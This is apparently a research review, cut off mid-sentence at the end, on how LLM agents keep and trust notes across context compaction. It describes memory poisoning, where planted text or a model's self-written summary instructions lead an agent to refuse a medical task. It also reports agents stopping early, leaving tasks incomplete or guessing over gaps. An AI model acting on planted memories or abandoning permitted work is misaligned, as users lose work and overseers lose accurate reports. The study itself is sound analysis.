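A claim that appears in an agent's goals, its notes and every recent summary may come from a single observation, though the agent might take it more seriously because it is repeated. Suppose an agent thinks a door is equally likely to be locked or unlocked. It looks once, judges that the door is locked, and writes this down. If it judges doors correctly 80% of the time, the odds that the door is locked are now 4 to 1, and copying the note into later summaries doesn't change them.

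Ten summaries then repeat the claim. A model that copies faithfully will write "locked" whether the door is really locked or not, because it is working from the previous text and not from the door. For each copy, therefore,

P(copy | earlier note, door locked) / P(copy | earlier note, door open) = 1

The agent updates the odds by multiplying them by this ratio, so they stay at 4 to 1 after all ten summaries. If it mistook the copies for ten new observations, it would multiply the odds by 4 each time and reach about 4 million to 1.

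Copying can also introduce errors. If each summary has a 1% chance of garbling the claim, such as by attaching it to a different door, the claim has a 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%, chance of surviving all ten. The final version then has roughly a 0.80 × 0.90, or 72%, chance of being true. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) found that models' memories became less reliable as the models kept rewriting them. Agents that could choose whether to merge their original records kept them by default, and did better than agents that had to merge them.

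A note can sound more certain than its source while being less reliable. In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon (2026) gave two commercial memory systems tentative remarks such as "a user mentioned Alice was promoted". Both systems rewrote them as plain statements that Alice was an administrator, although she was only allowed to view files. Agents deciding on access requests then relied on those statements.

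Kwon also gave five models different versions of the claim directly. With the plain statement, all five wrongly granted 81% of requests. With "probably", the rate fell to between 0% and 40%, depending on the model. Naming a source mattered much less. When Kwon falsely attributed the claim to an official "system of record", the rate was again 81%. The models would have been more careful with the original wording, but the memory systems had removed it.

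### Choosing which notes to check

Agents do not always check the notes where a mistake would do the most harm. In *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked*, Nakayashiki (2026) gave each of six Claude and GPT models six short notes from earlier work and let it look up the sources of two. According to one note, a targeted discount had lost customers and must not be used again. A later record had withdrawn this prohibition, but the agent could learn this only by looking up the note's source.

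The models looked up the later record in about 20% of cases, and 77% of their final decisions followed the outdated prohibition. When Nakayashiki used one of the two lookups to show them that record, the number of decisions consistent with it rose from 34 to 145 out of 150, so the models could evidently use the correction once they saw it.

An agent should check a prohibition that may be outdated, because if it simply obeys, it may never discover that the prohibition has expired. For example, an agent that wrongly believes a discount is forbidden never tries it, whereas one that wrongly believes the discount is allowed may at least see the bad results. In a later experiment, Nakayashiki added one sentence telling agents to prefer checking notes that limited an action they were considering. This raised the share of correct decisions by 89 percentage points. The outdated prohibition always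 blocked the tempting choice in that experiment, so the gain would probably be smaller in ordinary work.

Sometimes the event that makes a note false has no obvious connection to it. *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that records that a software library has passed a security check. The result depends on one of the library's components, which in turn depends on a digital signing key. Later the agent receives a message that the key is no longer valid, but the message doesn't mention the library. When the user asks the agent to publish the library, a search of its notes finds only the old record that it passed.

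In simulated histories of this kind, agents with an ordinary memory published 62% of the items that had failed for such indirect reasons. When an agent saves a result, the researchers' system, Tether, records what the result depends on. If any of those things later fails, a program marks the result as unsettled, and the agent can check it again. Agents with Tether published 0.3% of the failed items and made 37% fewer checks than agents that checked everything. Agents with two other memory systems, A-Mem and Graphiti, made more than 80% as many checks as agents that checked everything and published about 9% of the failed items.

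Tether can only follow connections that it has recorded. When the histories mentioned the dependencies and the results in separate sessions, agents published between 9% and 22% of the failed items. Many everyday connections are never written down. For example, if a user mentions a new job in another city, an agent should doubt its note about the user's usual train. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 400 scenarios in which a later remark made an earlier memory false without contradicting it. According to Hu and Ramachandran, the best model scored 55.2%.

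### Otto's notebook

Philosophers discussed reliance on written notes long before language-model agents existed. In *The Extended Mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) imagine Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he needs to know in a notebook. To get to the Museum of Modern Art, he looks up the address in his notebook, while Inga, whose memory is normal, recalls it. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled the address. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto also believed it before he looked it up, because the notebook does for him what memory does for her.

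"The Extended Mind" counts a written record as part of a person's memory only under certain conditions. Otto uses his notebook constantly, can easily get at its contents, and automatically endorses what he finds there. He also consciously accepted each entry when he wrote it, although the paper presents this last condition as less clearly necessary.

One objection is that Otto has no belief about the museum's location until he opens the notebook. Before then, he believes only that the notebook contains the address. Clark and Chalmers reply that this adds a pointless step to the explanation. Nobody explains Inga's trip by citing her belief that the address is in her memory. Otto uses his notebook just as routinely, so they think explaining his trip requires no belief about the notebook either. The philosopher Brie Gertler, a critic of the argument, considers this claim about beliefs more contentious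 than the idea that tools can be part of a person's thinking.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet seldom consulted its notes, so they were a poor candidate for memory under these conditions. Opus 4.5's notes came much closer to meeting them. But Otto automatically endorses what is in his notebook, which makes it like a memory and also lets errors in it persist. If the museum moves, he will still go to 53rd Street, and if he forgets the wasted trip before he corrects the entry, he will go there again. Inga can make the same mistake, but she may also remember that her last visit was years ago or that she read about a move. Otto has such clues only if he wrote them down.

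The checking rule suggests a compromise in which an agent endorses most of its notes automatically, as Otto does, but treats a note as testimony when a mistake would have serious consequences or when later events could have made the note false.

### Sources, dates and second opinions

To follow that rule, an agent needs some idea of how likely each note is to be wrong. It can estimate this better if the note includes its source and date. In *Building an agentic memory system for GitHub Copilot*, GitHub (2026) describes coding agents that store each fact with a reason and references to the supporting lines of code. An agent opens those lines before using the fact. This takes only a few quick reads, so c is small. When GitHub planted false memories with irrelevant or nonexistent references, the agents consistently found the contradictions and corrected the entries.

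In a trial, developers accepted 90% of the coding agent's proposed changes when it had this memory and 83% when it did not. The trial tested the whole system, so it doesn't show how much checking alone contributed. GitHub automatically deletes these memories after 28 days, which limits how long an outdated fact can do harm but also removes facts that are still true.

A source shows where a claim came from, but not whether it is still true. *TRACE* (2026) gives the example of a booking confirmation, which is still genuine after someone cancels the booking. Hu and Ramachandran's results show that dates have a similar weakness. The agent needs to know when someone last confirmed the fact, and rewriting the note should not change that date.

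Notes should also separate what the agent observed from what it concluded. "Pressed the switch; the left gate opened" is still useful if the agent's theory about the switches turns out to be wrong, while "The switch controls the left gate" doesn't show how little evidence there was. In a second Kimi K3 run, Hu removed the fixed list of things to record and warned the model that it would forget anything it left out of a rewrite. The model then marked some claims as verified and others as unverified leads, and it did not repeat the parcel errand.

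But that model also wrongly concluded that certain trees were steps it could climb. It labeled this conclusion "hard-won", added a warning not to explore the area blindly again, and didn't revise it when the screen showed otherwise. An agent's label for its own conclusion is no more reliable than the reasoning behind it. A record of what the agent had tried and what had happened would have helped more. Hu compared only one run of each kind, and the second run cost 38% more because its longer notes used more tokens.

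A general warning does not work well either. When Kwon marked the false memory as "unverified", wrong approvals fell from 77% to 18% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 but did not fall for two other models. A stronger instruction not to trust the memory stopped the wrong approvals, but the agents then referred every request to a human, even when the memory was correct. Agents decided correctly in every case when they could also look Alice up in a reliable directory.

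A second model can provide such a check only if it has evidence that the first one lacks. During the *Pokémon Blue* runs, another copy of Gemini reviewed the play every 25 steps and tried to identify false beliefs. It read the same context as the player, including any false goals, and Google found that it sometimes caused fixations itself. In the coding harness described earlier, the evaluator clicked through the running program, so it could find a broken record button whatever was in the notes. *The Verifier Tax* (2026) found that adding planning and verification to an agent multiplied its token use by 2.0 to 2.8, so review makes most sense for decisions with a large L.

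Sources matter even more because the agent may not be the only author of its notes. An outsider can put text in a web page or an email in the hope that an agent will save it, and the agent may later mistake it for its own conclusion. In Kwon's tests, one planted sentence about Alice had the same effect as an honest remark that had gone out of date. A planted entry fails Clark and Chalmers's last condition because the agent never had grounds to accept it, but its wording may not reveal this.

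Filters that look for suspicious language will miss some of these entries. Convective's *AI Agent Memory Poisoning* describes an OpenAI report on an unreleased model that, in rare cases during training, wrote unwanted instructions into its own summaries. After compaction, the model ignored an instruction to disregard its developers' messages, but it obeyed one to answer in at most 30 words without using tools, and gave a short refusal to a medical research task. The instruction it obeyed looked like an ordinary task requirement. The model could have recognized it as false by comparing it with the original request, if the harness had kept that request in the context.

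## What agents believe about their remaining context

An agent can also be wrong about the state of its own context. Its answers to questions about memory are poor evidence of what it believes, since it can correctly explain context windows from its training data and then start a job that doesn't fit in the space it has left. Its actions are better evidence because they depend on how much space it thinks it has, what it expects to happen when that space runs out, and whether it realizes that earlier material is missing.

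### Stopping with space to spare

Cognition had to rebuild its coding agent, Devin, for Anthropic's new model Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (Cognition, 2025) describes the model as the first the company had seen adjust its behavior to its context window. When the model believed it was near the limit, it summarized its progress and settled more quickly on fixes that would finish the task. It also took shortcuts or left tasks incomplete, even when it had plenty of room. Developers call this "context anxiety", a term that describes the behavior and implies nothing about feelings.

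The model also ran more commands in parallel early in the context window and became more cautious later. It wrote more notes to itself toward the end, and it sometimes spent more tokens on summaries than on solving the problem.

The model's estimates of its remaining context were consistently too low but very precise. Cognition gives no figures, but an agent with 60,000 tokens left might, for example, estimate that it has 21,400. Such a precise number looks measured even if the model guessed it.

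Instructions at the start of the conversation did not stop the model from wrapping up early, so Cognition repeated them at the end of the prompt. It also enabled the model's million-token window but capped the context at 200,000 tokens. The model had no more usable space than before, but it behaved as if it had plenty and stopped taking shortcuts. This suggests that the early stopping depended on the model's estimate of its remaining space rather than on the length of the text. Cognition presents the workaround as an engineering trick and does not report how many runs it compared.

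The context resets in Anthropic's coding harness, described earlier, addressed the same behavior, which compaction alone had not stopped. Anthropic's explanation is that compaction doesn't give the agent a clean slate. This is a little puzzling, because a freshly compacted context has plenty of space. Perhaps the summary still read like the record of a long session that was nearly over.

One of Anthropic's accounts describes the behavior as largely removed in Claude Opus 4.5, and another describes it as gone. It has since reappeared in a milder form. According to Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5*, that model in rare cases suggests a new session, offers to hand the work over, or trims its own work during very long sessions, mostly when the harness shows it a countdown of its remaining tokens. Anthropic gives no rates for any of these models, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

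### How a model can know its remaining space

A model's remaining context is its context limit minus the amount already used. The model can roughly estimate the amount used from the text in front of it, but the server or harness sets the limit. The same 150,000-token history fills 75% of a 200,000-token window and 15% of a million-token one. Unless something in its context states the limit, the model has to guess, perhaps from the limits it worked under in training.

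Anthropic's servers send some models a count of their remaining tokens, a feature Anthropic calls context awareness. The model receives its total budget at the start of a conversation, such as 1,000,000 tokens, and an update after each tool call, such as 35,000 used and 965,000 left. This probably explains Cognition's workaround, since a model with the larger window would have received the larger number. It is unclear why exact counts did not also prevent the low estimates that Cognition saw.

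Few current models have this feature. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* lists only Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic has retired from its own platforms, and the small Claude Haiku 4.5. With other models, the harness determines what information the agent receives about its remaining context. Claude Code, for example, shows the user but not the model how full the context is, according to hesreallyhim's *context-awareness*, the page for a plugin that gives the model this figure. Without the plugin, a model asked how much space remains mostly guesses from the length of the conversation.

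An agent can have a correct count of its remaining tokens and still misjudge when it will lose text. With the default compaction threshold on Anthropic's servers, an agent with a million-token window could learn that it has 850,000 tokens left just before a summary replaces its history. To plan around compaction, it would need to know the threshold as well as the window's size.

A harness may also limit how many tokens an agent can use on a task, whatever the size of its context window. Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes a countdown for this limit, available for several Claude models. The countdown includes the model's reasoning, tool calls and tool results, and it counts each token once, however often the harness resends it.

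Developers can easily get this count wrong. Suppose each step adds 2,000 tokens to the history and the harness resends the whole history every time. After 20 steps, the agent has processed 40,000 tokens, but the prompts add up to

2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 20) = 420,000

Anthropic warns that Claude wraps up too early when a harness under-reports its remaining token budget. For example, a harness that subtracts the length of every prompt from a budget of 500,000 tokens could show the agent 80,000 remaining when the correct figure is 460,000. After compaction, the agent may instead see too high a figure. The server keeps no record of the tokens used earlier, so the countdown restarts from the full budget unless the harness supplies the remaining amount.

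If the token budget is obviously too small for the task, such as 20,000 tokens for several hours of coding, Claude may refuse, cut the task down drastically or stop with a partial result. This looks much like context anxiety, but it is reasonable if the budget is real.

### What developers tell models about the limit

Developers now often tell the agent what will happen when its context fills up. For harnesses with compaction, Anthropic recommends a prompt that begins, "Your context window will be automatically compacted as it approaches its limit". The prompt also tells the model that it can continue indefinitely, should save its progress before the context refreshes, and should never stop a task early to save tokens. An earlier edition of Anthropic's guide, for the Claude 4 models, contains the same text.

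Anthropic advises developers using Fable 5 to hide the token count where possible. If a harness has to show it, Anthropic suggests telling the model "You have ample context remaining" and instructing it not to stop, summarize or propose a new session because of context limits.

Other developers deliberately show the count. Bernstein, a program that runs coding agents, starts every message with a line showing the tokens, money and steps remaining. Bernstein's *Task budgets countdown* explains that without this line, an agent may start writing one more file just before the program shuts it down. The two policies suit different limits. An agent needs a countdown if it must stop when its budget runs out, but has much less use for one if its harness will compact the context and let it continue.

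These assurances are not always accurate. An agent working from a summary does not continue from where it left off if the summary has lost a rule or a decision. "Ample context remaining" is fixed text that a harness could send with 2,000 tokens left. If the harness then stops without compacting, an agent that believed the message could lose any unsaved work. Anthropic's longer prompt is safer in this respect because it tells the agent to save its progress.

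Agents also stop early for reasons unrelated to context. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1* describes a model that sometimes announces its next step without taking it, or asks permission for something the user has already requested. The recommended prompt includes "Do not stop because the context or session is long", but Anthropic attributes much of the prompt's effect to its opening sentence, which tells the model that it is working autonomously. So when an agent stops after several hours, the cause may not be a belief that it is running out of context.

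### Choosing when to compact

If an agent can decide when to compact, its choice shows what it believes about its context. Let R be the number of tokens left, W the number it needs to finish the current part of the work, and s the length of the summary. The agent can finish that part first if

W + s < R

Suppose an agent has 60,000 tokens of context left and needs 30,000 to finish a calculation and 3,000 to write a summary. It has room to finish first, so the summary can include the result instead of a half-done calculation. If it thinks it has only 20,000 tokens left, it will compact partway through the calculation. If it overestimates the remaining space, it may run out before it reaches a good stopping point. It also has to estimate how many tokens the calculation will take and know which details it would lose by compacting now.

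The best evidence on how well models make this choice comes from SelfCompact, in which the harness regularly prompts the model to decide whether to compact and gives it criteria. Li, Zhang and colleagues tested whether the criteria mattered by removing them and letting the model decide for itself at each step.

| Accuracy | Fixed schedule | Model decides without criteria | Model decides with criteria |
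|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp (GLM-4.7-Flash) | 35.4% | 33.6% | 41.2% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (GLM-4.7-Flash) | 50.0% | 51.9% | 54.1% |
| DeepSearchQA (GLM-4.7-Flash) | 39.1% | 37.6% | 44.0% |
| Olympiad mathematics (Qwen3-4B) | 41.4% | 40.9% | 45.5% |

Without criteria, the models chose when to compact about as well as a schedule that ignores what the agent is doing, with differences within the normal variation between runs. With criteria, the models did better on all four benchmarks. On web research, they also compacted earlier, usually well before the history had filled 30% of the window. On the hardest questions in BrowseComp-Plus, this raised accuracy by 5 to 20 percentage points over the fixed threshold.

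Li, Zhang and colleagues conclude that models without guidance cannot reliably tell when their own context is making them perform worse. The criteria concern the state of the work, such as whether a sub-question is settled, so a model can apply them by reading the text in its context, even if it cannot tell how much space is left or how well it is working.

The comparison also changed two things at once, since the harness both supplied the criteria and asked the question at regular intervals. A reminder alone might have helped the models that rarely compacted without criteria. The researchers tested only open-weight models and suggest that frontier models may recognize a deteriorating context without help.

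Cognition's observations suggest a similar weakness in Sonnet 4.5, a frontier model in 2025. The model wrote more summaries as it approached its own estimate of the context limit, so their timing depended more on how much space it estimated was left than on the state of the work. Cognition saw some early skill at managing context in the model but did not consider it reliable.

### Noticing what has gone

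After compaction, an agent can usually tell that it is reading a summary, because many harnesses label it, but it has much more trouble recognizing what the summary leaves out. Cognition found this when it let Sonnet 4.5 rely on its own notes instead of Devin's memory system. The notes sometimes paraphrased the task and omitted important details. Performance fell, and the agent did not seem to realize that it lacked the information.

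Some of the controlled 2026 experiments described earlier provide indirect evidence about how agents handle such gaps. In the AppWorld tests by Min, Wu and colleagues, agents seem to have gone back for missing information only after an error, so they probably didn't notice the gap right away. But Liu's agents made many more lookups after the harness dropped older text, so agents look for missing information in some settings.

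If a summary seems complete, no error may warn the agent that something is missing, as when an agent submitted the wrong total for payments from coworkers. In the earlier mushroom example, the agent guessed after a badly timed summary. Li, Zhang and colleagues found that an agent without compaction used up its budget on the same question and gave no answer. Compaction here replaced a visible failure with a wrong answer that a user might accept.

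These experiments measured errors, lookups and final answers, but not how often an agent knew that something was missing. To measure that, researchers could remove one fact from a summary, leave the original in a searchable transcript, and give the agent a task that requires the fact. They would count how often the agent looked the fact up, admitted that it didn't know, or guessed. They would also need runs with the fact left in the summary to count unnecessary searches, because otherwise an agent that always reread the whole transcript would get a perfect score.

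One user's anecdote shows all three responses. *The locked chat* (EshAlora, 2026) describes an interactive thriller of more than 6,000 messages played with Claude models. After a compaction in September 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 continued the scene without information about events from a few scenes earlier, and filled one gap with a wrong guess. When the user asked what it could see of the past, it answered that it had only a brief summary and its own note files, then tried two ways to find the original text.

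Both attempts failed. After earlier compactions, the app had told the model that a file contained the full conversation, but this time the file began at the latest compaction. The tool for reading old chats reportedly returned only a notice that the content was redacted, because a safety filter had flagged the chat. The user then retold the missing events and the model wrote them down. The model described its situation correctly once the user asked, but a moment earlier it had guessed despite having that knowledge.

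### A false belief or a learned habit

An agent that stops early with plenty of space left may falsely believe that its window is almost full, or that its work will be lost when the window fills. If so, correcting the belief should change what the agent does. Cognition's workaround fits this explanation, as does Anthropic's warning that Claude finishes too soon when its budget is under-reported. The belief also seems to have affected several behaviors in Sonnet 4.5, including how many commands it ran at once.

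Alternatively, the agent may have learned in training to wrap up whenever a context limit seems near. Suppose an attempt scores 1 if the agent finishes the whole task, 0.6 if it stops early with a partial result, and 0 if it runs out of context. The agent should then continue only if its chance of finishing in time is above 60%. A model trained this way could keep wrapping up at the same point even in a harness where automatic compaction keeps it from running out of context.

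Such training could also explain the low estimates. If overestimating the remaining space is nine times as harmful per token as underestimating it, the best estimate is one that is too low 90% of the time. The low estimates would then reflect caution that was useful in training rather than a failure to count tokens.

Anthropic has not published enough about how it trained Sonnet 4.5 to show whether training produced the habit. It says it trained its context-aware models to persist until the very end, so if training did produce the habit, Anthropic probably didn't intend it. Kellogg (2025), in *Sonnet 4.5 is not fungible*, guessed that Anthropic had trained Claude Code's habits into the model, including summarizing before compaction. Cognition also suspected training, because the model saved notes to files without being told to. Both were outsiders who inferred this from the model's behavior.

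An experiment could distinguish between the two interpretations by changing only how much context an agent is told it has left, while keeping its history and actual remaining context the same.

| What the agent is told | If it acts on beliefs about its situation | If a low count triggers a habit |
|---|---|---|
| Plenty of space left | Keeps working | Keeps working |
| Little space left, and the session ends at the limit | Saves or finishes what it can | Wraps up |
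| Little space left, and compaction is automatic | Saves its progress and keeps working | Wraps up anyway |

The two readings predict clearly different behavior only in the last row. Cognition's workaround changed the model's estimate of its remaining space, so it resembles a comparison of the first two rows, where both readings predict much the same behavior. Anthropic's assurances are closer to the last row, but they combine a fact about compaction with an order not to stop, and an agent could obey the order even if it still expected to lose its work. A better test would state only the fact and check whether the agent also changed its plans in other ways, such as by starting a long job it would otherwise have avoided.

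Another test could be how an agent behaves after several compactions. If its summary mentions them, the agent has good evidence that reaching the limit does not end its work. If it still wraps up early each time the count gets low, habit is the better explanation. Sonnet 4.5 kept wrapping up early despite compaction, which is weak evidence for habit, but Anthropic does not report what information the model's summaries contained about earlier compactions.

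## What the failures show about self-modeling

An agent that misjudges its remaining context is wrong about one fact concerning itself. The failures in long runs might suggest something broader, which is that these agents have no working self-model, meaning nothing that represents their own situation and limits and guides their actions accordingly. The argument for this has three premises and a conclusion:

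1. An agent that works across compactions and resets has to write for a reader who lacks the text now in its context.
2. To write well for that reader, the agent has to represent its own later state, including what it will have lost and what it can still look up.
3. Agents fail in ways that such a representation would prevent.
4. So they lack a working self-model.

Even if the premises are true, the conclusion is too strong. People who know they forget things still write shopping lists they can't understand later. A failure may mean that an agent's self-model is inaccurate, or that the agent didn't use it that time. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped early, for instance, it seems to have acted on an estimate of how much context it had left, so it probably represented that limit, but wrongly. At most, the premises can show how good an agent's self-model is in some respect.

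### Whether good notes require a self-model

An agent has to write for a less informed reader only when files or the harness's log would not already preserve the information. This need arises mainly with summaries, and with things like decisions and reasons that the agent has to choose to write down.

It is more doubtful that an agent must represent its later state to write good notes. Li, Hou and colleagues rewarded a model only for completing its task, and its summaries still became more detailed and more useful. The trained model also compacted its context less often and made fewer tool calls than the original. It may have learned only that summaries with file paths and exact error messages tend to lead to success, without representing its later state.

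One reply is that a self-model may consist of such a skill. *RECAP* makes this more plausible, because it penalizes a summary for changing what this particular model does next. Leaving out a fact the model learned in training adds almost nothing to the penalty, while leaving out a user's rule can add a lot. A model that learned to avoid this penalty perfectly would write summaries as though it had an accurate model of which facts it could do without.

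Catching a fly ball shows why it is hard to settle whether a skill counts as a model. A baseball outfielder can catch the ball by watching it and running so that the angle of their gaze stays constant, without calculating where it will land. But this works only while the player can watch the ball, and a player who knows only this method can't mark the landing spot in advance.

An agent might write good summaries out of habit rather than from a useful self-model. A practical test is to change its situation, for example by telling it that the next reader won't be able to open the project's files. An agent with a useful self-model should then copy more from those files into its summary, while an agent with only a habit will write much the same summary as before.

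Some evidence suggests that models summarize out of habit. The open-weight models that Cim and colleagues tested wrote summaries of a few thousand tokens at most, however long the history was. The skill that CompactionRL teaches also seems tied to its training conditions. On SWE-bench Verified, the trained model scored 66.4% with an 80,000-token window and compaction, but 61.8% with a 160,000-token window and no compaction, even though the larger window let it keep more of its history word for word.

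### What else could have caused the failures

A failure supports the third premise only if the agent, with the same vision, reasoning ability and harness, would have avoided it had it better understood its own later state. Many well-known failures don't meet this condition. Opus 4.5 overlooked the key card in Silph Co. because it misread the screen and assumed that items on the floor were worthless. Knowing what it would later forget would not have corrected either mistake.

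It also would not have helped in the AppWorld task about payments from coworkers, because the summary presented an unchecked total as the answer, which would have misled any reader, including a different model or a person. When text was copied from a terminal, the harness, Pi, was partly responsible because it did not pass the agent's reasoning to the summarizer. The agent could have preserved its decision by stating it in a message, but only if it had known how Pi worked.

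The best example for the argument is Opus 4.6's deletion of its note on what the floor switches looked like. The note may have seemed redundant because the model still had the same information in its context. Had the model kept in mind that this context would soon be gone, it would have realized that the note was about to become the only copy. Even this explanation is a guess, since the model could also have deleted the note because it misjudged which facts mattered.

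### Vending-Bench

A simulated vending machine business removes some of these complications, because the work needs no vision and each step is easy. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gave each agent $500 and a machine that cost $2 a day to operate. The agent ordered goods from suppliers by email, set prices, and told a helper agent to restock the machine and collect the cash. Each model had five runs, each lasting up to 2,000 messages and using about 25 million tokens.

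At each step, the harness gave the model only the last 30,000 tokens of its history. The model could save notes in a scratchpad, in a store of labeled entries, and in a database that it could search by meaning.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, finishing with an average of $2,218 in cash and goods. One person who played for five hours finished with $844. But Sonnet sold nothing in one run, and every model had runs that went badly wrong, usually in the same way. An email gave the expected delivery date for an order, and on the morning of that date the agent assumed the goods had arrived, although they sometimes came later in the day. Its attempt to restock the machine then failed. Instead of waiting or checking the inventory again, it began trying to solve a larger problem that did not exist.

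In one run, Sonnet announced that it had closed the business. When the daily $2 fee kept leaving its account, it reported the charges to the FBI as cybercrime.

To see whether long contexts caused the failures, Backlund and Petersson compared the average day each model's sales stopped with the average day its 30,000-token memory filled up.

| Model | Sales stopped (day) | Memory full (day) |
|---|---|---|
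| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 102 | 51 |
| o3-mini | 86 | 52 |
| GPT-4o mini | 71 | 57 |
| GPT-4o | 65 | 50 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 50 | 47 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 35 | 33 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 25 | 111 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 15 | 9 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 8 | 32 |

The correlation was only 0.167, and the researchers concluded that the breakdowns did not seem to come from memory limits. The correlation is weak evidence for this, because leaving out one model, Gemini 2.0 Pro, raises it to 0.81. But a high correlation would not show that a full memory causes breakdowns. Each run had a message limit, so a model that used many messages per simulated day would fill its memory on an earlier day and also have fewer days to sell anything.

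The timing is better evidence. Sonnet kept selling for an average of 51 days after its memory filled. Its input no longer grew during that time, so increasing length can't explain why it eventually stopped selling. Two models stopped selling before their memories were full.

The other seven, though, stopped after the harness had begun discarding old text, so the averages don't rule out that some agents failed because they had lost information they needed. The misread delivery dates probably had a different cause. Sonnet's memory took about 51 days to fill, so an email from a few days earlier would normally still have been in it.

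Truncation may have made recovery harder once an agent had gone wrong. In its worst run, o3-mini started writing out the names of its tools instead of calling them, and continued for about 1,300 messages until the run ended. By then, much of its context may have been repetitions of this mistake, a pattern that a language model is likely to continue.

Agents' note-taking is more relevant to self-modeling. Backlund and Petersson gave GPT-4o mini a memory of 10,000, 30,000 or 60,000 tokens. It used its note-taking tools about equally often at all three sizes, although an agent that loses its history sooner has more reason to write things down. This is evidence against a self-model only if the model could tell how much of its history it would keep. The model also performed worse with more memory, so keeping more text did not by itself make it more coherent.

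Sonnet wrote a long summary of each day in its scratchpad but never reread them. The researchers suggest that writing the summaries may still have helped it reason. If so, notes can improve an agent's work even when they aren't written for a later reader. The human player, by contrast, used the scratchpad for supplier addresses and account numbers, which are useful only if someone looks them up.

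Later models rarely collapse like this. *Vending-Bench 2*, from Andon Labs, the company Backlund and Petersson founded, simulates a full year and adds dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who demand refunds. It also has better tools for notes and reminders. The best models use their tools at a steady rate all year, with no sign of decline. In *Reality*, a 2026 Latent Space podcast interview, Backlund said that models now survive the whole year every time.

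Backlund also recalled that very full context windows caused the early models to break down, which is hard to reconcile with the paper. One interviewer suggested that repetition also contributed, since Sonnet kept trying to close the business and kept seeing the same charge.

An agent can survive the year without running the business well. GPT-6 Astra averaged $15,515 and GPT-6 Sol $14,428, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*.

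The scores are also a poor measure of coherence alone. In the conference talk *Vending-Bench*, Petersson (2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.8 earned much less than Opus 4.7 and attributed the drop to Anthropic's removal of training meant to develop business skills. Opus 5.5 also earned less than Opus 5, although nobody has suggested that it was worse at remembering what it was doing.

Better reasoning, training on long tasks and better tools are a simpler explanation for why the breakdowns stopped than a new ability to model oneself. The original mistake about deliveries concerned the world rather than the model itself, and a model can avoid it by checking the inventory twice.

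### From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.7

Claude's progress in Pokémon is harder to interpret, because its notes clearly improved along with its play, but so did its use of text already in its context. Viewers saw little sign that Claude 3.7 Sonnet recalled anything older than the last few messages, even when the harness was still sending much more. Opus 4.5 often referred back to events from about the previous 15 minutes. An agent doesn't need to anticipate a reset to use text it can still see, so this better use of context was an improvement in general skill.

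Better vision and longer button sequences also helped Opus 4.7 finish the game.

Opus 4.7 also showed signs of planning for a later loss of memory. It wrote down puzzle solutions it had already used, and it saved screenshots. In one city, it passed a Pokémon Center and mistook it for a shop because of its blue roof. When it later saw the real shop, it used a saved screenshot to work out which building was the Center. A saved picture is useful mainly to an agent that may later need details missing from its notes. However, the developer had supplied the screenshot tool, and the model may have saved pictures routinely.

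A controlled comparison could separate general skill from skill at handling resets. Let A be a model's score when it keeps its full context and B its score when the harness regularly clears it. The extra improvement in handling resets is

E = (B_new − B_old) − (A_new − A_old)

Suppose the newer model raises the score with full context from 50 to 70, and the score with resets from 20 to 60. General skill would account for about 20 points of the second gain, leaving E = 20 for the part it doesn't explain. Those 20 points could come from writing better notes or from reading them better. To tell which, the researchers would also need to give each model the other's notes.

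Nobody has done this with the Claude models in Pokémon. The closest result comes from *Slay the Spire*, where a notes folder helped Fable 5 three times as much as Opus 4.8. This suggests that the ability to benefit from notes can improve separately from skill at the game, but does not show which part of that ability improved. General skill and changes to the harness explain most of the progress viewers saw from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.7, and better self-modeling may also have contributed.

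### The comparison with amnesia

A viewer compared Opus 4.5 to a person with anterograde amnesia, who can no longer form lasting new memories. The best-known patient, Henry Molaison, lost this ability after brain surgery in 1953. He kept much of his general knowledge and could follow a conversation, but he soon forgot it. A language-model agent also keeps its general knowledge but loses the events of the task, and both the patient and the agent depend on written records to continue earlier work.

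A single wrong note can do a lot of damage because neither the patient nor the agent remembers the events that would contradict it. Clive Wearing, a British musician with severe amnesia, instead rejected true notes because he couldn't remember the experiences behind them. In his diary, he repeatedly wrote that he had just become conscious for the first time, and he crossed out earlier entries making the same claim. An agent that rechecks everything after each compaction similarly fails to rely on notes that are correct.

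The comparison fails in several respects, most importantly that a model can reread its past exactly. A patient who reads a diary learns about a past afternoon but does not get the experience back. If the harness has saved an earlier context in full and sends it again, the model is in the same position as before, with the same probabilities for what it does next. So for an agent with a complete log, forgetting is often a problem of finding the right text.

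The agent also loses information much more suddenly than Molaison did. It may have hundreds of thousands of tokens available word for word at one step and only a summary at the next. Molaison's new memories usually faded within a minute or so once his attention shifted.

In one way, the agent is worse off than Molaison. The psychologist Brenda Milner had him trace a star while watching his hand in a mirror, and he improved over three days, although he didn't remember having done it before. An ordinary agent keeps no such skill from practice, so it has to save what it has learned as a note or program.

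Finally, people with amnesia have lost an ability they once had, whereas a language model may never have had continuous memory. The model may still be bad at working without it, because people with ordinary memories wrote most of the text it learned from. Their notes often leave out whatever they expected to remember, and a model that imitates them may leave out the same things. Training on tasks with compaction could correct this, but nobody has found a way to restore the kind of memory Molaison lost through training.

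### Keeping a history in a world the agent can change

Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant discuss a more general form of this problem in *Embedded Agency* (2019), using two imaginary agents. Alexei plays a video game from outside, so nothing in the game can affect his body or thoughts. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change, and her thoughts and memories are part of it. Most mathematical theories of ideal agents describe someone like Alexei.

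One such theory is AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal learning agent. AIXI chooses its next action from the complete record of its actions, a, and observations, o:

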